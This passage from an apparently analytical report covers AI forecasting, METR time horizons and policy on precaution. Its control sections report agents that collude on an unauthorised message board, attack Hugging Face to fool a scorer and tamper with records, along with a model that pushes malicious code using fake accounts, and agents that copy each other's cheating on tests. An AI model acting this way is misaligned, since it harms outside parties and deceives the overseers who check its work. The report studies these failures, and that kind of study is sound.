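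The ledger is compatible with Todd's more favorable verdict. In the ledger, a prediction counts as missed if its deadline passes, whether the event happens three months later or never, while Todd considers how late it was. The ledger's five predictions are also a poor sample of what company leaders expect, because they were picked for being attention-grabbing.

### How METR measures progress

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

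METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The geometric mean of their successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average, becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t. It has this form:

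p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated that GPT-5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take 25 minutes. These estimates give a k of about 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

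The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) concluded from this trend that in under five years agents would be able to complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.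 Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

If horizons had doubled every seven months from 50 minutes, they would have reached about six hours by then. That extrapolation was too low by a factor of about four, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

The choice of trend matters just as much for the next forecast. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, it will grow by a factor of 3.3, to about 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks.

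### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves differ, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a computer can mark them, whereas real work often depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less.

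Work that requires judgment is harder to measure, and models are worse at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of this kind from METR's November tests. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, and a program can't easily check whether a research direction is promising.

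The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the November figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. At the current rate, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so an error in their level matters much less to a long-range forecast than an error in their growth rate would. The true doubling time could differ from the estimate if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, a possibility that remains untested.

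Testers must also keep finding longer tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If horizons reach 270 hours, testers will have to build tasks that take a skilled person weeks, then pay several people to do them.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a broader criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the work that employees actually give to agents. An extrapolation from benchmark scores implied that in September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this was 133 times the length of the tasks that OpenAI's own agents completed at that rate (about 12 minutes), and 177 times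 the length for Google's (about 9 minutes).

The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR result. METR's 27 hours in November was for 50% success, a much easier standard. In October, Todd thought METR's figure for 80% success was on track to reach about six hours by the end of the year, which would still be about 30 times OpenAI's figure. Researchers may also give agents vague or even impossible tasks that no test would include. Even so, anyone who reads a time horizon as the amount of ordinary work a company can hand over to agents will badly overestimate that amount.

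### Is AI speeding up its own development?

All these extrapolations assume that progress continues at a steady rate. Recursive self-improvement would make that assumption false, because each model would help produce the next one sooner. For example, the first doubling might take 3.6 months and each later one 10% less time than the one before.

| Assumption | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
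|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 90 hours | 290 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

After three years the last row has no finite answer. That can't happen in reality, because experiments take time and chips are limited, but nobody knows when these limits would begin to matter. In the first year, accelerating progress would be hard to distinguish from steady progress because the measurements are so uncertain.

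The most detailed evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR staff were also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

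The estimate depends heavily on how the data are analysed. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the published graph and found that the data also fitted quite well with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

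Readers drew very different conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

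Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledged that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain from AI. In the debate that followed an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, one commenter explained that if researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and need both in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double their output.

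EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures on agents used in its own research. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone.

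In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that OpenAI had done so on time. This is a rare example of an ambitious company forecast that came true by its deadline, although OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had been met. In August 2026, its agents put in 3.1 working days for every day of human work, but people still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

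Google is starting to release similar data, but Anthropic has not. Naam calls that irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Without comparable figures, outsiders can't tell whether the speed-up METR estimated is unique to Anthropic.

These results suggest that AI now does a great deal of the work of AI research but makes few of the decisions about what to pursue. This can still speed up a laboratory, since much of its progress comes from running more experiments and fixing faults sooner. Whether the speed-up becomes self-reinforcing depends on how soon models also learn to choose good research directions, the kind of work METR found them weakest at.

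### Can forecasters correct for their errors?

One response to this record is to distrust forecasts altogether. If specialists can be wrong by decades about AI's progress in mathematics, a government would be unwise to rely on their estimate of when AI will be able to run a serious cyberattack alone. It also cannot simply defer to the company leaders whose forecasts came closest, because they have products to sell and several of their most prominent predictions were too optimistic.

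The more hopeful response is that most of the errors ran in one direction, so forecasters can adjust for them. By the end of 2025, Todd had done this by trusting the faster trend and expecting scores to multiply, and reports more accurate forecasts since. Anyone who had added up to a year to the company leaders' dates would also have done well. Doubling times have been fairly regular too, even though the level of any single model is uncertain.

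But these errors are not independent. Most of the forecasts that proved too slow date from late 2024 and 2025, and many were too slow because forecasters doubted that a recent speed-up in progress would last. One shared surprise doesn't prove a permanent bias towards caution. Forecasters who now make every forecast faster to compensate will overshoot if the recent gains from reinforcement learning run out.

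Regular trends have also been easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. In March 2025, METR had six years of data to support its estimate of a seven-month doubling time. It suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024, but it had data on only a few recent models and needed about ten more months of results to confirm the change. A trend in an average also gives little warning of a particular breakthrough. For example, extending a trend line would not have given the researchers who expected to wait until 2054 for a Millennium Prize problem to be solved the date of the solution.

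The record therefore supports forecasts of general progress over several months, as long as forecasters give a range and revise it often. It gives much less support to plans that depend on a particular ability arriving in a particular year. This is a serious problem for governments because they act slowly compared with the trend. In the 18 months a law might take to come into force, horizons could grow from 27 hours to about 160 hours at the older rate, or to about 860 at the current one.

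## Can developers control how their models behave?

Forecasts of capability and pace don't predict what a model will do with its abilities. Developers try to control this by training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and by telling them what is off limits in each task. They also run agents in sandboxes, which are computers closed off from the rest of the network, and use filters and monitoring software to catch what the training missed. In July 2026 these controls failed in two security tests, after the testers had deliberately switched some of them off.

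Many failures of control involve reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Reinforcement learning that rewards this behavior can make the model more likely to look for other flaws.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that Amodei later cited in calling for pacing began as a test of how well OpenAI's agents could break into software. On 7 July OpenAI started running them on ExploitGym, a collection of security exercises. In each exercise, an agent must use a known flaw in a program, and no other method, to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, and let many of them run for days. An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible because the flaw could not lead to the flag.

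Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, investigated what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents on an internal OpenAI system, and asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files without OpenAI's authorisation, and about 700 of those agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

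The agents found a way to generate the flag for any exercise within hours of making contact. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked, not to steal the answers as many people assumed. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had generated.

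The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 reasoned about helping other agents. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But these objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to. Agents also tried to evade automated checks and tamper with records of their own actions, though they seldom reasoned about deceiving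 people.

OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had breached Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. Earlier signs included agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and an outage caused by their activity on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, erased the board in use at the time and restarted on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day, because erasing the old one had not changed the models' tendency to look for such channels.

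OpenAI emphasises that the conditions were unusual. The agents ran without the safeguards it applies to its products, and some had far more computing time than any customer gets. They behaved worst when they had a lot of time and a task that might be impossible. The hardest 22% of the exercises made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained its agents to communicate with each other in some settings. It has since isolated its test systems more strictly and now monitors agents' reasoning and actions more closely. The unusual conditions make a repeat in an ordinary chatbot unlikely, but customers who give agents long tasks may also set an impossible one without realising it.

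The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out. They could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, for much of the reading. They caught errors in its analysis and expect they missed others. Their agreement with OpenAI also ruled out investigating how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse.

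Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident had surprised her. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. On this view, developers also have to change what their models try to do.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

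Less than two weeks later, a government test went wrong in a similar way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well several models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI found that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

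XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst case. After failing to solve the challenge by permitted means, Mythos 5 concluded that the simulated network used software from a public project and tried to insert malicious code into that project, which belonged to a real programmer unconnected to the test. The agent emailed the programmer to urge approval and used fake accounts to add pressure. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called this an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried again. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

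The testers had made mistakes too. The instructions for some challenges put the part of the network needed for the solution off limits, and Mythos 5 tried to attack it anyway in seven of the ten runs with this conflict. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which places the responsibility on the people running the test.

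Mythos 5 may have attacked because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise, since its reasoning referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run with simulated responses. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary, and the researchers added statements to this summary suggesting that the programmer was real and had no connection with the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every replay, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

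So confusion alone can't explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the evidence Mythos 5 gave for its belief that the programmer was simulated didn't support that belief. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the programmer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The bad inferences they identified all favoured the conclusion that let the task continue, which they call "motivated reasoning". Such reasoning could make a model harder to supervise, because someone who reads it will find an explanation that seems innocent.

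Five of the six other models in the replays also attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question. Even so, a developer can't rely on a model's answers about right and wrong to predict what it will do in the middle of a long task.

### Are newer models better behaved?

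To find out how common such attacks were, the British team ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Attempted attacks | Main reason for not attacking |
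|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
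| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |

The Anthropic results are encouraging. The models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, and Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays of the original incident either. The reasons the models gave for not attacking also changed. This matters because an agent that stops because it can't create an email account may well attack when it can. If it stops because the target is a stranger, that reason still applies when the attack becomes easy.

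OpenAI's models went in the opposite direction. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September that Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. Newer models do not automatically behave better, and their greater skill can make things worse by letting them overcome practical obstacles that stopped earlier ones.

The models' comments about their surroundings make both trends harder to interpret. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they would respect the limits they had been given. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs.

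According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Both explanations could be partly right, and the simulations do not show how much each contributed. The models' stated reasons cannot settle the question either, because a model that suspects a test might adjust its stated reasons as well as its behaviour.

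Records of real activity are useful because they don't depend on a convincing simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In each case the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work and found no other case as serious, which suggests such incidents are very rare. But an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four, and the larger one relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged.

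Lesser forms of cheating are much more common. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in another AISI study had cheated on security tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so after finding hundreds of others already attacking it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined how much other agents' example influences an agent's behavior. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents.

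Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

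Rejecting the cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network was told to cheat in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

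Agents seem to have treated an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. Just telling lone agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. A teammate's cheat also shows an agent a method that works, which may explain why so many agents copied cheats that had been rejected.

Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating. When a team contained one cheater and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning that the test was faulty and cheating was against the rules cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the shared record showed a cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after one warning. A company that runs teams of agents therefore has good reason to remove cheats from shared records before other agents see them.

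The choice of model also made a great difference. The 94% figure comes from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic's models are generally resistant.

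All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule against cheating. But the weights and the rule were the same whether agents worked alone or in teams, so a developer that tests its agents one at a time can badly underestimate how often they will cheat together.

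### Differences between models

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without telling anyone.

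Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

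Cheating rates differed nearly eightyfold between products on sale at the same time, which suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, such as how carefully they find and repair flawed training tasks. We would not expect so large a gap if training large models with rewards made cheating unavoidable. The tracker doesn't show which choices made the difference. A model's maker is also not a reliable guide to how often it cheats, as Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

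Reducing everyday cheating may also prevent more serious misconduct. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

A model that behaves well on ordinary tasks may still behave badly under pressure. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model with the lowest cheating rate, attacked outsiders in 32% of the British simulations. OpenAI may have improved the model between the two versions, but the tests also differ. Gray Swan's agents did routine work, whereas AISI's had already failed repeatedly at a hard problem and had their hacking filters turned off.

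### Is full control impossible in principle?

Some researchers believe that better training can never solve the problem completely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that people will not be able to control an AI much more intelligent than they are.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody could have both complete safety and complete control over a superintelligent system. He illustrates different kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally will brake at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A more sensible car will wait until it can pull over safely, and a more perceptive one might guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop. A car that acted entirely on its own view of the passenger's interests might drive to the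 gym instead. Literal obedience is dangerous, but the more the car relies on its own judgment, the less control the passenger has.

Critics can accept this trade-off without accepting the conclusion. People who hire a doctor or a pilot give up some control but can still dismiss them. The aim that matters for policy is keeping people able to correct or shut down the system when its judgment is bad, which is more modest than controlling its every action.

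The other part of the argument is that nobody can fully verify what an advanced AI will do. It draws on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way.

Suppose an engineer had a perfect checker that could tell whether any given program would ever do harm. For any program P, the engineer could write a new program that runs P in isolation and does something harmful only after P finishes. The new program does harm if and only if P finishes, so the engineer could use the checker on it to find out whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

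The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about particular ones. They have done so for seL4, the core of an operating system, and for CompCert, a program that translates code into machine instructions. They wrote both in a way that made such proofs possible. A checker can also get around the theorem by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe, which means it rejects some harmless programs but never approves a harmful one.

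Language models also differ from the programs in Turing's proof, which may run forever. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and a developer can limit how many tokens it produces. In principle, someone could check its response to every possible input, but there are far too many inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens.

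The main obstacles to verifying today's models are practical. Nobody has written a precise mathematical definition of harm that covers everything an agent might do on the internet, and researchers understand too little of what the weights represent to prove much about a frontier model's behavior. Engineers could instead prove that the sandbox around a model is secure, which is closer to their work on seL4. Yampolskiy's supporters can reply that such a proof covers only the software it describes. It can't stop a person from connecting the sandbox to the internet by mistake, or a clever system from persuading someone to let it out.

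Tests can also provide useful statistical evidence of a model's reliability. If a model completes 10,000 independent test runs without a serious failure, a developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a company whose agents carried out ten million tasks a day could still face up to 3,000 serious failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues had to exclude GPT-6 Astra from their analysis of the replayed incident because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

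## Does uncertainty about AI justify limits before harm is proved?

Poor forecasts and imperfect control do not by themselves show that governments should restrict AI. Governments that act before harm is proved may hold back something harmless, but if they wait for proof they may act too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change its course but doesn't know which effects to guard against. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time a technology's effects are obvious, businesses, laws and habits have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

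Bengio and colleagues call a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". The abilities of AI models change quickly, but researchers need time to find out how those abilities affect society. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma is milder for harms that researchers have already documented, such as fraud using AI-generated media. It is worst for abilities that models don't have yet, because the evidence about those comes from theory, modelling and laboratory studies.

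Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and advised decision-makers to prefer options that would be quick and cheap to correct if they proved wrong. By this standard, an online model that its developer can withdraw is better than published weights, and a rule with an expiry date is better than a permanent ban.

### The precautionary principle

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a weak form of the precautionary principle, because a measure must still be worth its cost.

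Strong forms of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners issued in 1998, says that people who want to carry out a risky activity should have to show that it is safe. Under the weak form, a government could require developers to test whether their models help people make biological weapons before anyone had used one to do so. Under the strong form, developers could not release a model until they had shown that it would not help. The 2023 open letter's demand for systems that are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes close to the strong form.

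AI companies have sometimes taken precautions without proof of harm. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That fits the weak form, since a regulator applying the strong form would have kept the models off the market until that risk was ruled out.

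The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option. A regulator that withholds a new drug until it is certainly safe protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. The principle therefore forbids both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thought the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks, especially new and vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

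The debate about AI offers an extreme example. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström discusses a paper that answers warnings about superintelligence with "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves radically, and the paper treats superintelligence as the best hope for such an improvement. Someone who applies the strong principle to both dangers can neither build superintelligence nor refrain from building it.

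Supporters of precaution can answer by reserving it for irreversible catastrophes, and Sunstein accepted a principle of this kind. The danger of delaying a cure then looks less like the danger of human extinction. If a cure arrives ten years late, many people die, but later generations still benefit from it, whereas extinction would leave no later generations.

But limits may carry lasting dangers of their own. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) favours restraint in principle but worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian regimes an advantage. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. If a limit could itself cause permanent damage, a government has to compare the size and likelihood of the dangers on each side, and the precautionary principle provides no method for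 doing so.

### When is it worth waiting?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the decision whether to develop a natural area to show how to value keeping an option open. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build a dam there next year, but it can't restore a valley it has flooded. Preservation therefore has extra value whenever the government may learn something useful in the meantime, even if it doesn't dislike risk and cares only about the average outcome.

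A simple model applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose releasing an AI system now brings a benefit B but, with probability p, also causes an irreversible harm H. Waiting brings a loss b and, with probability q, reveals whether release would cause the harm. On average, releasing now is worth B − pH. Suppose this is positive, so release is worthwhile on present knowledge.

Waiting changes the decision only if the developer learns that the harm is real. The developer then keeps the model back, which avoids H but gives up B. In every other case it releases the model as it would have done anyway. Waiting therefore gains H − B with probability q × p, and it pays if

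q × p × (H − B) > b

For example, let B = 100, H = 1,000 and b = 5.

| Probability of harm (p) | Average value of releasing now | Chance of learning the truth (q) above which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | Waiting never pays |
| 1% | 90 | 56% |
| 5% | 50 | 11% |
| 10% | 0 | 6% |

If the probability of harm is 5%, waiting is worthwhile when it has more than about an 11% chance of settling whether the model is harmful. At 0.5%, even certain knowledge would be worth only 4.5, less than the loss from waiting. Above 10%, releasing the model loses more than it gains on average, so the developer has no reason to release it until something lowers the estimate.

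Uncertainty alone doesn't decide whether to wait. Two people may agree that nobody knows whether a model is dangerous and still reach opposite conclusions, because one thinks danger is far more likely or expects to learn more from a delay. Supporters of waiting have to explain what people would learn in the meantime, while opponents have to explain why the danger is so unlikely or the delay so harmful.

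The result also depends on the harm being hard to reverse. Suppose the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, limiting the total harm to 60. Release would then be worthwhile even if the harm were certain, so there would be no point in waiting to find out. This favours gradual release of models that a company keeps on its own computers, because the company can learn from real use and still withdraw the model. The argument doesn't apply to models whose weights are published, or to models that could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed.

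News of danger is useful only if somebody can act on it. If there is only an even chance that bad news would stop the release, waiting is worth half as much, and at a probability of 5% the required q doubles to about 22%. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes slowing AI down from "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow it down if stronger evidence of danger appears. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock consider the case for keeping such options open overwhelmingly strong for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible. They argue that governments should build the capacity to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it.

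People who disagree about how likely AI is to cause harm can agree more easily on preparing limits than on imposing them now, because preparation is usually less burdensome. Opponents can reply that governments tend to use the powers they acquire, and that a government able to block AI models may do so for reasons other than safety.

### A model of gradual adoption

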